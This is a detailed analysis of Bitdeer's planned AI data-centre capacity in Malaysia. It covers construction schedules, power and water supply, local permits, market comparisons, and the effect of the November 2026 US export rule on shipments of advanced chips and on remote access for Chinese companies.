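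24/7 Wall St. argued after the November results that the backlog and the Tydal lease now matter more than the loss, although the loss per share was well above the $0.34 that analysts had expected. According to Griffin, the research firm OptimistFi thinks Bitdeer has to turn its mining and hosting capacity into lasting gross profit before capital spending overwhelms shareholders. Bitdeer hasn't done that yet, with a gross margin of 3.4%.

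Insider Monkey's *Bitdeer (BTDR) Fully Contracts A102. Can Signed Demand Become Profitable AI Revenue?* lists four factors that will decide the return on A102: getting the site running, the prepayments, the remaining funding and the margins. Bitdeer should be able to report on all four during 2027, because A102 is due to start service in the first quarter. The site's first full quarter of service will show how much customers pay per megawatt and how much of that Bitdeer keeps. By then the first halls at A901 may be ready, and Bitdeer will have to persuade lenders and customers to finance a site seven times as large as A102.

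## Power, permits and delivery dates in Malaysia

A901's operator should finish handing over the 67 MW in the second quarter of 2027, but customers probably won't be able to use the whole site until September at the earliest, and perhaps not until the end of the year, because Bitdeer still has to install and test the computers after each hall is handed over. At A201, the 21.7 MW hall in Johor Bahru, Bitdeer expects this to take about three months. EconoTimes reported in October that the building should be ready for service in January 2027 and that Bitdeer aims to have it fully equipped and running in April.

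### From first power to first customer

A large data center usually draws its electricity through its own substation, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the building can use. The utility may have power available well before that substation is ready. In October 2025, Bitdeer planned to energize the substation at Clarington, Ohio, in the first half of 2027, months after the utility expected to have the power available, according to the financial news site TipRanks.

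After energization, the operator tests the building without computers in it. Engineers bring in load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the racks would, and run the cooling at full capacity. They also cut the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. A leaking pipe or a badly set breaker is much cheaper to fix at this stage than after $5 million racks are installed. Once the building passes, it is ready for service and can be handed over. Bitdeer gave the first quarter of 2027 for A201's handover and January for its readiness, so the two dates probably describe the same event.

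Bitdeer then brings in the racks and connects them to power, coolant and the network. Its engineers look for leaks, run the GPUs hard for days to expose faulty ones, and test the links between racks. The customer normally runs its own software on the machines before it accepts them and the full charges begin.

Bitdeer's first GB200 systems in Malaysia went through these last steps a year ago. TipRanks reported in November 2025 that eight of them were due online in early December. Bitdeer (2026) reported that it deployed and tested them in December, that prospective customers began trial runs, and that it launched the service in January. That is a reasonable pace, but eight racks are 2% of what A901 would hold.

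A201's schedule allows about three months for 128 racks, or roughly ten a week. At that pace, Bitdeer would need about nine months to install the estimated 395 racks at A901, finishing around December if it started in March 2027. With more crews working in several halls at once, it might finish at the end of September, three months after the last handover. Both estimates assume that Bitdeer finds customers early enough to order the racks.

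### The schedule

| Facility | MW | Building | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A102 | 9.5 | Under construction at the end of July 2026 | First quarter of 2027 |
| A201 | 21.7 | Ready for service in January 2027 | April 2027 |
| A901 | 67 | Handover in the first and second quarters of 2027 | Whole site by September to December 2027 (estimate) |
| A202 | 65.1 | Needed by the first quarter of 2028 to count toward the 350 MW target | A few months after handover |
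| A103 | 60 | First power in the first quarter of 2028 | Mid-2028 or later (estimate) |

EconoTimes' account of the November results mentioned no change to these dates. After A901, A202 matters most to the target, because without it the secured total would drop to about 268 MW.

Three of the five buildings, A102, A201 and A901, should be delivered within about six months of each other. Together they would need some 580 racks, which would take more than a year to install at ten a week. Bitdeer could spread out the work by filling A901 as customers sign, but it would pay for empty space in the meantime.

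In February, on Bitdeer's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), chief strategy officer Haris Basit described a Malaysian expansion of 10 to 15 MW in leased space. By the end of October, the company had signed for about 223 MW there that was not yet running.

Basit also predicted that the shortage of AI computing would last "well into 2027". If he is right and the shortage then eases, A901 will fill up just as customers get more choice. A two-quarter delay would push the full site's opening into 2028.

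### Bitdeer's record on dates

Bitdeer has missed most of the dates it set for AI projects in late 2025, by very different amounts.

| Project | Date given in late 2025 | What happened, or the date as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 systems in Malaysia | Online in early December 2025 | Launched in January 2026 |
| First GB300 systems | Delivered in December 2025 | Two clusters running by about May 2026 |
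| Tydal | Complete in the fourth quarter of 2026 | First phase on time, last phase in the second half of 2027 |
| Knoxville | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Wenatchee | Fourth quarter of 2026 | No date |

The GB300 date in the third column is less reliable than the others because it comes from Rallies' *Bitdeer Deploys Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Clusters, Reports 90% GPU Utilization*, an automated summary of company news. It also overstates the delay, because Bitdeer would have needed some weeks to install the systems after they arrived.

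Bitdeer was late by weeks or a few months when it only had to install computers, and by three quarters or more when it had to convert a building. It only has to install computers at A901, which is encouraging, but the operator still has to finish the building, and Bitdeer's record doesn't help predict whether another company will finish on time. When Bitdeer announced the first A102 contract, it listed site readiness, power availability and equipment deliveries among the risks.

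### A901 in the Malaysian market

Bitdeer is a small newcomer in one of Asia's busiest markets for data center construction. Malaysia had 1,039 MW of data center capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, including 602 MW in Johor, according to property company Cushman & Wakefield's market update *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026). Johor's total had nearly doubled in six months.

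| Compared with | MW | A901's share |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction in Malaysia | 1,039 | 6.4% |
| Under construction in Johor | 602 | 11% |
| Operating in Johor | 1,110 | 6.0% |
| Under construction or planned in Johor | 3,088 | 2.2% |

The Johor rows are included only for scale, because A901 may not be in Johor. If it is elsewhere in Malaysia, its capacity equals about 15% of the 437 MW under construction outside Johor.

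All of Bitdeer's unfinished Malaysian capacity would be 21% of Cushman & Wakefield's national figure. This overstates Bitdeer's share of the market, because the figure is for the first half of the year and work on A103 may not have started by then.

Estimates of the market also differ widely. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* cites another property company, Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL), which counted 1,500 MW under construction in Johor and 600 MW around Kuala Lumpur. By that count, A901 makes up only about 3% of national construction. The estimates may differ because JLL includes whole campuses and Cushman & Wakefield counts only the buildings in progress.

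JLL expected Malaysia's operating capacity to rise from about 1,025 MW to 2,100 MW during 2026. Johor added about 215 MW in the first half, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Malaysia would have to add capacity much faster in the second half to reach JLL's forecast, so some of the data centers in that forecast are probably running late.

### Why Malaysia

Much of the demand came from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of the land and electricity they need. Since 2022 it has allowed only limited new capacity. Developers who wanted to serve Singapore went across the strait to Johor. Malaysia's operating capacity grew by 80% in the first half of 2024, mostly in Johor. In RETalk Asia (2024), Vivek Dahiya of Cushman & Wakefield attributed the growth to spillover from Singapore, the speed of developers, ready-to-use infrastructure, and low costs.

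Bitdeer also expanded into Malaysia from Singapore, where it has its head office and runs its oldest H100s. Basit described the expansion as building on the Singapore business, whose customers work in biomedicine, robotics and gaming. Staff can drive from Singapore to Johor, and data crosses the strait in a fraction of a millisecond. From Cyberjaya, about 300 km away, a request takes a few milliseconds to reach Singapore and return. A chatbot user waiting several seconds for an answer wouldn't notice that delay, and it hardly matters for training.

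Construction is cheaper too. A mid-range data center costs $14.4 million per megawatt to build in Singapore, according to TechNode Global's report on Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 cost guide. Malaysia is not among the guide's three cheapest or three most expensive markets, so its cost should be between $7.2 million and $10.6 million per megawatt. A building of A901's size would then cost $250 million to $480 million less than in Singapore. The operator gets that saving first, and Bitdeer gets a share only if the operator had to compete for a tenant. The GPUs cost about $2 billion in either country.

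Electricity in Malaysia is cheaper than in Singapore but costs more than Bitdeer usually pays. The average base tariff in Peninsular Malaysia has been 45.4 sen per kilowatt-hour since July 2025, or about $110 per megawatt-hour. Bitdeer's average across its sites is $44. Its mining business barely makes a gross profit at that price and would lose heavily at $110.

An AI data center can afford the higher price. Electricity for a full A901 would cost about $40 million a year less at $44 than at $110, but at A102's price the site would earn that much in 13 days. Opening two weeks earlier would therefore make up for a year of the extra cost of Malaysian power, which explains why a Bitcoin miner with cheap power in Norway and the United States would rent a hall in Malaysia.

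Other AI cloud companies seem to have reasoned the same way. PRC Magazine's *APAC Data Centre Investment Hits Record US$11.6 Billion* quotes Matt Madden of the property company CBRE, who finds that access to power increasingly matters more to these companies than a location's traditional advantages. He names India and Malaysia as the main beneficiaries.

### Rivals with their own power

Some of Bitdeer's competitors in Malaysia have secured long-term electricity supplies themselves. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center operator, signed a 21-year agreement in June 2025 for 500 MW of renewable energy from Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the utility that runs Peninsular Malaysia's grid. In June 2026, DayOne announced further contracts with two TNB businesses for solar power, including power from panels floating on hydroelectric reservoirs, which brought its total above 1,000 MW.

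Over a year, solar panels in Malaysia average less than a fifth of their rated power, so 500 MW of them would supply roughly 90 MW, somewhat more than A901's 67 MW. DayOne will still need the grid at night, but the contracts may protect it from changes in fuel prices, and they help it attract customers with climate targets. Bitdeer's operator may have similar contracts, but Bitdeer hasn't mentioned any.

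YTL Power, a Malaysian energy group, is a more direct rival. Since 2023 it has worked with Nvidia on an AI data center at Kulai in Johor, where it rents out GPUs as Bitdeer does. YTL owns the campus and has a solar project there, so it controls the building and part of its power supply, while Bitdeer controls neither at A901.

### Grid connections and tariffs

A developer who wants tens of megawatts first asks TNB whether the local network can carry the load. TNB studies the request, and the two sides agree on a maximum demand and on who pays for new cables and substations. The work can take three years or more, mainly because of the time needed to obtain transformers and build transmission lines. In 2023 TNB introduced a fast track for data centers that aimed to shorten the wait to about a year.

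The fast track helps with the connection but doesn't add generating capacity. Johor's operating, unfinished and planned data centers total about 4,200 MW, roughly a fifth of the peninsula's 2024 peak demand of around 20,000 MW. Developers may never build many of the planned sites, and data centers rarely draw their full capacity. Still, TNB has to plan for a large part of that demand, and a new gas power station takes years to build.

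A901 has probably passed the period of greatest risk. An operator that plans to hand over halls from early 2027 would normally have had its grid agreement and most of its substation in place by October 2026. A103 is more exposed because its first power is more than a year away.

The price of electricity can change after a site is connected. The July 2025 tariff reform raised the average base rate by about 14% and introduced a monthly adjustment that passes changes in fuel costs on to users. If Bitdeer bears such increases at A901, a further 25% rise would cost it about $17 million a year, or 7 cents per GPU-hour. That is small next to the estimated break-even price of $2.90, and much less than the differences between Bitdeer's customer contracts.

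### Water for cooling

Liquid-cooled racks consume almost no water themselves, because the same coolant recirculates. A data center's water use depends on how the building releases heat outdoors. Many use cooling towers, which evaporate water to carry heat away. Evaporating a liter removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower handling 67 MW of heat would evaporate about 28 liters per second, or 2.4 million liters a day, roughly the household use of 10,000 Malaysians.

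The alternative is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator and uses fans instead of evaporation. It needs more electricity and space, and it works best when the coolant is much hotter than the air. Racks like the GB300 can run on fairly warm coolant, which makes dry cooling more practical in Malaysia than it would be for a conventional hall that needs chilled air. A901's operator may therefore be able to choose between dry and evaporative cooling, at least for the heat that the liquid carries.

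The difficulty with water is supply, not cost. A town's treatment plants and pipes can deliver only so much, and residents notice when the pressure drops, so a state that is short of water can reasonably refuse a cooling tower. The developer could easily afford to run one. Even at $2 per cubic meter, 2.4 million liters a day would cost less than $2 million a year.

### Approvals and local opposition

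Malaysia's federal government regulates electricity and grants most tax incentives, while the states control land and have considerable influence over water. A data center developer with a federal incentive and an agreement with TNB may still need planning permission from a local council.

Johor has become more selective about data centers as its market has grown. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet applications, and the committee rejected about 30% of them in its first months. In late 2025 a member of the state government said Johor had also stopped approving the designs that use the most water. A liquid-cooled AI hall with dry coolers would fit those priorities better than an older design with cooling towers.

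Opposition has since spread beyond government. *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, an August 2026 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes protests in Johor and other states over the pace of development. Johor has 76 of Malaysia's 187 operating and planned data centers. The firm advises developers to allow for opposition in their schedules from the start, and judges that problems with energy, water and local communities have all worsened since its earlier analysis.

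The federal government has strong reasons to let data center construction continue. Pinsent Masons, citing official figures, reported that data centers and cloud computing made up 88.9% of approved investment in information and communications technology. A national ban therefore seems unlikely, but a state or council could still slow individual projects.

Including halls that are not yet open, Bitdeer's Malaysian capacity is about 87 MW in Johor, 72 MW in Cyberjaya, Selangor, and 67 MW at A901. A freeze in Johor would affect about two thirds of the total if A901 is also in Johor, and at most two fifths if it is in another state.

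### Whether scarcity helps Bitdeer

If permits and grid connections become harder to get, companies that already have space should benefit. A newcomer would have to wait or pay more, while Bitdeer would have ten years of capacity at A901 on terms it agreed in 2026. Two of its three autumn agreements, A202 and A103, are on campuses it already uses, where permission to expand may be easier to get.

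Bitdeer may also have overcome credit concerns that keep out similar companies. PRC Magazine reports that some landlords remain cautious about AI cloud tenants, particularly those without an established credit record. Bitdeer is loss-making and fairly new to the business, but it persuaded operators to commit 192 MW to it in about ten weeks. It may have had to offer deposits or guarantees to do so.

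The operators hold most of the scarce assets, including the permits, the grid connection and the building. Bitdeer benefits from this scarcity only to the extent that its contract fixes the fee. If the fee follows market prices or the operator can pass on new costs, some of the gain will go to the operator. When the ten-year contract ends, the operator can charge whatever the market allows.

A shortage of data center capacity is also some way off. The 602 MW under construction in Johor would increase the state's operating capacity by more than half, even if officials approved no more sites. Outside Malaysia, developers in Bangkok had 859 MW under construction in mid-2026, two and a half times as much as six months earlier, and Jakarta's total had doubled to 395 MW. A company training a model can use GPUs in any of these places, so a shortage of Malaysian permits would raise the cost of Malaysian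 data halls more than the price Bitdeer can charge for computing.

The possible gain is also modest compared with the cost of a delay. If scarcity made new space 20% more expensive than Bitdeer's estimated fee of $160 million a year, Bitdeer would pay $32 million a year less than a newcomer, or $320 million less over the ten-year term. At A102's price, a late grid connection that delayed A901 by six months could cost Bitdeer as much as $500 million if customer contracts kept their original end dates.

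## Who may use Nvidia chips in Malaysia

A late export license could delay A901 as much as a late grid connection could. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a US license to ship GB300 racks to Malaysia, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Bitdeer is headquartered in Singapore, so it doesn't qualify for the exception. Once the racks are running, the same rule limits how much computing Bitdeer can rent to Chinese companies without a further license.

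### Shipping, moving, owning and renting

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. Its rules differ for shipping a chip to Malaysia, sending it on to another country, owning it in Malaysia through a foreign company, and letting a customer use it over a network (remote access).

| Act | US rule in December 2026 | What it means for GB300 racks |
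|---|---|---|
| Shipping to Malaysia | Needs a license unless the recipient is US-headquartered | Bitdeer's racks need one |
| Sending on from Malaysia | Depends on the destination and the recipient | China and Singapore, among others, need one |
| Owning in Malaysia | Depends on where the owner or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Only US-headquartered owners can receive racks without one |
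| Remote access | Needs a license above a set amount of computing for Chinese companies | The limit is about 200 GPUs |

The license requirement for Malaysia comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also covers Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips shipped there may reach someone the US government wants to keep them from. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide license requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the government never enforced it and has now abolished it. In practice, exporters could ship GB300s to a Singapore company's hall in Malaysia without a license until this November.

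US export rules cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the shipment starts, so a rack from an assembler in Taiwan needs the same license as one from Texas. The new rule keeps that worldwide reach, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The rules still apply after a chip arrives. Sending a GB300 from Malaysia to China requires a license, which BIS is very unlikely to grant. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider case by case applications for weaker chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with conditions such as testing by an independent laboratory and a list of remote users in China and several other countries. The GB300 is much too powerful to qualify. Bitdeer would also need a license to move racks to Singapore, its home country, or to sell them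 to most other companies in Malaysia. The new rule adds no such requirement for Norway, where Bitdeer owns sites.

BIS considers where a company is headquartered as well as its address. Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a license to buy GB300s through a Malaysian subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement, which BIS settled in guidance on May 31, 2026. Malaysian and Singaporean owners now need a license too, though BIS will probably treat their applications more favorably.

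Remote access was almost unrestricted until this autumn. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a country like Malaysia.

### The limit on computing for Chinese companies

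Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles, and takes the highest result across its formats. A GB300 GPU reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second in the four-bit format FP4, without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore about 60,000, and the limit works out as:

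12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GPUs.

The limit of 200 GPUs is less than three racks, or 0.7% of the 28,400 GPUs that A901 could hold. At A102's price, 200 GPUs would bring in about $8 million a year. The limit allows more of the older chips, about 750 H100s, because it is set by computing power rather than the number of chips.

A customer with 200 GB300s could do useful work, such as adapting an existing model or serving a modest number of users, but couldn't train a leading model in a reasonable time. Under the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 23 days on all of A901 and nine years on 200 GPUs.

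The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Bitdeer ran A901 and A201 as one cloud, the limit of 200 GPUs would probably apply to both combined. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

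BIS does not make clear whether each Chinese customer gets its own limit or all of them share one. It refers to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. A careful provider would count all its Chinese customers toward a single limit, because it could lose access to Nvidia's chips if it guesses wrong.

BIS counts a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. It applies the same test to Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes, more than 20 in all, including Iran and North Korea. The nationality of a company's founders or staff does not determine its status, and neither does having a minority shareholder in China.

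The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows each user. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of GPUs for this purpose without a license. The same GPUs could train a language model, so the provider would need a way to check what the customer was running.

### Existing contracts and the provider's duties

The rule does not exempt existing contracts. A data center already supplying more than the limit to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

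The 90-day grace period covers only data centers that were providing the service before the rule came out. A contract signed in September 2026 for a hall opening in 2027 does not qualify, because the service had not begun. The rule also has a 30-day exception for some shipments already on their way, which is too short to help with racks not yet scheduled for production.

A provider can't avoid the limit by importing racks for an American customer and later renting them to a Chinese one. BIS treats that change as a new transfer, and whoever makes it, including the data center's owner or operator, needs a license. At A901, that would most likely be Bitdeer, which will control the GPUs and choose the customers. The company that runs the building would still be wise to ask who the customers are, because the rule mentions data center owners and operators, and a tenant cut off from Nvidia's chips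 might stop paying its fees.

BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers, including whether they are owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, from the listed countries. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't avoid having it by deliberately not asking. The rule covers indirect access, so a provider that sells to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are. A provider could limit Chinese use in the contract, but it would also need the right to check that the customer complies.

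This makes anonymous resale much harder. A reseller may not want to name its customers to a provider that could approach them directly, and it may not know them all when it signs.

### Three possible customers

Suppose a Singapore-based provider runs licensed GB300s in Malaysia. The table shows whether it would need a remote-access license to rent computing to each of three customers, assuming it has no other Chinese customers.

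| Customer | 150 GPUs | 5,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | No | No |
| Chinese company | No | Yes, unless it runs a recommender system |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | No | Yes, unless it runs a recommender system |

The US laboratory could rent the whole hall, but the provider would still have needed a license to import the racks because they go to a Singapore company, even if every user is American. The laboratory could probably avoid that license by buying the racks itself and renting only space, power and cooling. It would then be the company receiving the chips, and the exporter would only have to file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

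The rule therefore favors colocation over AI cloud when the customer is American and the provider is not. This is awkward for Bitdeer at A901 because it is itself a tenant there, but subletting would help pay the building fee if a license for Bitdeer's own racks were late.

The Chinese company could rent 150 GPUs, but a second Chinese customer renting the same number might put the data center over the limit. The provider would have to track the total and, if the second rental would exceed the limit, refuse it or apply for a license.

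The Singapore subsidiary gets the same treatment as its parent. Even if it had a Singapore address, local directors and a Singapore bank account, the provider would still have to trace its ownership to its ultimate parent. A company that has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore is a harder case. It should count as Singaporean if the move is genuine and no Chinese parent remains, but a provider would want good evidence of where its executives work before renting it 5,000 GPUs.

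### Bitdeer's position

Bitdeer is headquartered in Singapore, so its history with the Chinese company Bitmain does not by itself make it Chinese under the rule. According to its annual reports, founder Jihan Wu holds a separate class of shares with ten votes each, which gives him control of the company but doesn't change where it is headquartered. BIS officials may still ask about his control and Bitdeer's past when they review a license application, because they are judging the risk that chips will be diverted.

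Bitdeer's office in California doesn't qualify it for the American exemption either, because the test is where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Bitdeer would have to move its headquarters to the United States to qualify.

Bitdeer does not name its AI customers, and its published figures do not show their nationality, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remote-access limit affects any of its contracts.

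Bitdeer needs a US agency to license its rack imports whoever its customers are, so its equipment deliveries no longer depend only on suppliers. About two thirds of its secured capacity is in Malaysia, and almost none of that was running when the rule took effect. US securities rules require listed companies to describe their material risks, so Bitdeer's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should show how seriously the company takes this risk.

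Any delay will affect A102 and A201 first. Bitdeer had procured more than 100 racks by October, but racks can arrive long after a company procures them. US regulations give the government 90 days to decide on a license application or refer it to the president, and that period can pause while officials wait for answers. If the racks for A201 were still abroad and an application was filed on the day the rule took effect, the racks might not leave until mid-February. The three-month installation would then end in late May instead of April, as planned.

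Bitdeer has more time at A901 because the operator won't finish handing over the halls until the second quarter of 2027 and Bitdeer seems not to have bought the racks. But Bitdeer plans to buy GPUs only after customers sign, and BIS will presumably want to know who will use them, so Bitdeer may have to find a customer, wait for a license and only then ship and install the racks. If the hall stood ready during a 90-day wait, the building fee for that period would be about $39 million, at the estimated rate of $160 million a year.

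A US buyer choosing between Bitdeer and an American cloud company in Malaysia can get computing from the American company without waiting for an import license. Bitdeer may therefore have to lower its price or let the customer cancel if the license doesn't come. Either would undermine Bitdeer's plan for A901, which depends on high prices and large prepayments.

The rule could also affect Bitdeer's mining business. According to Stan, it tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in the newly listed countries. Bitdeer designs its own mining chips and is headquartered in one of those countries, so the factories may ask it for more proof of what they are making, even though the rule isn't aimed at mining chips.

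### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia has its own permit rule for chips leaving the country. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a strategic trade permit, effective immediately. The ministry relied on a general clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead when they know or suspect that an unlisted item will be misused. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to its list of controlled goods.

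Bitdeer needs no such permit to bring GB300s into A901. It might need one to export them later, for example if it sold five-year-old racks to a foreign buyer in 2032, and it would also have to satisfy the US rules for the destination. These controls make used GPUs in Malaysia harder to sell, and so slightly less valuable as collateral.

The government was still trying to enforce controls on re-exports at the end of 2026. On November 13 the trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether legally (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). A deputy minister gave parliament a similar account six days later.

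Permits for chips leaving Malaysia don't give the government a record of which chips arrived. On December 1 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that he complained the authorities lacked proper records of the customers. Without those records, customs officers have no list of owners to visit and no way to notice when a rack goes missing, so they have to catch it at the port.

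### The security case

The United States already bars Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but BIS argues that they can do the same computing by renting the chips in Malaysia. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as aligning remote access with the restrictions on physical shipments. The agency is concerned that Chinese companies will train or run advanced models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

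The argument is strong for training. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working closely together, and rented GPUs work as well as owned ones. A limit of 200 GPUs prevents such training without restricting ordinary business use. The limit is less effective at restricting the use of finished models. Each request needs only a few GPUs, so a Chinese company could rent 200 from each of ten unconnected providers and use all 2,000 to answer requests. Training one model across ten distant sites would be much harder.

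BIS says it requires a separate license for shipments to Malaysia because of the risk of smuggling. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Ang reported that Indonesian officials inspected the company's Indonesian subsidiary and found unused server racks with the GPUs missing.

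If the allegations are true, they support licensing and inspection more than limits on remote access, because a missing GPU is a problem of physical control. The allegations concern one company, but BIS has put the same burden on every non-American buyer in five countries. This is easier to enforce than picking out suspicious buyers, but honest companies lose time and money.

### Objections from industry and Malaysia

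Lawyers object most to how BIS now treats past deals. Providers that built businesses on its advice that renting out computing was not an export could face questions about deals they believed were legal. Morrison Foerster says BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. The firm also suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the 12,000,000 limit and how linked sites count toward it.

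BIS also put the rule into force without asking for comments first, though it will accept them until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The lack of notice gave smugglers no time to rush shipments through, but it also left legitimate companies no time to prepare. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience. Companies may wait longer for clear answers if the officials who answer their questions didn't write the rule.

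The American exemption is harder to defend on security grounds alone, because a US cloud company's data center in Malaysia faces the same risk of theft as Bitdeer's. However, BIS can punish an American company more easily if chips disappear, and it will receive regular reports on the shipments. The exemption still gives American providers an advantage over Malaysian and Singaporean ones that may have equally good security.

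Malaysia first sought clarification of the rule. Johari said the government had questions about licensing and about data centers that provide services to third parties, which is Bitdeer's business. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington set out the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Industry leaders asked for clearer guidance and help with the costs.

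Lenders were already nervous before BIS announced the rule. Three days earlier, on November 13, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. A901's building is probably too far along for a lack of financing to stop it. But Bitdeer still has to borrow perhaps $1 billion for the racks, and a lender is unlikely to finance racks that may not get a license.

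Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that by December 6 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was calling the restrictions quite worrying but under control for now. He told two ministers to assess the effect.

Johari's complaint about missing records is the most practical of the objections, and Washington could partly meet it. License applications and exporters' reports will give BIS a much better list of who is importing chips into Malaysia, and BIS could share that list. It has good reason to, because it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and even tighter chip licensing. If BIS tightened licensing for all of Malaysia, a provider that had followed every rule would lose its supply of chips along with the smugglers.
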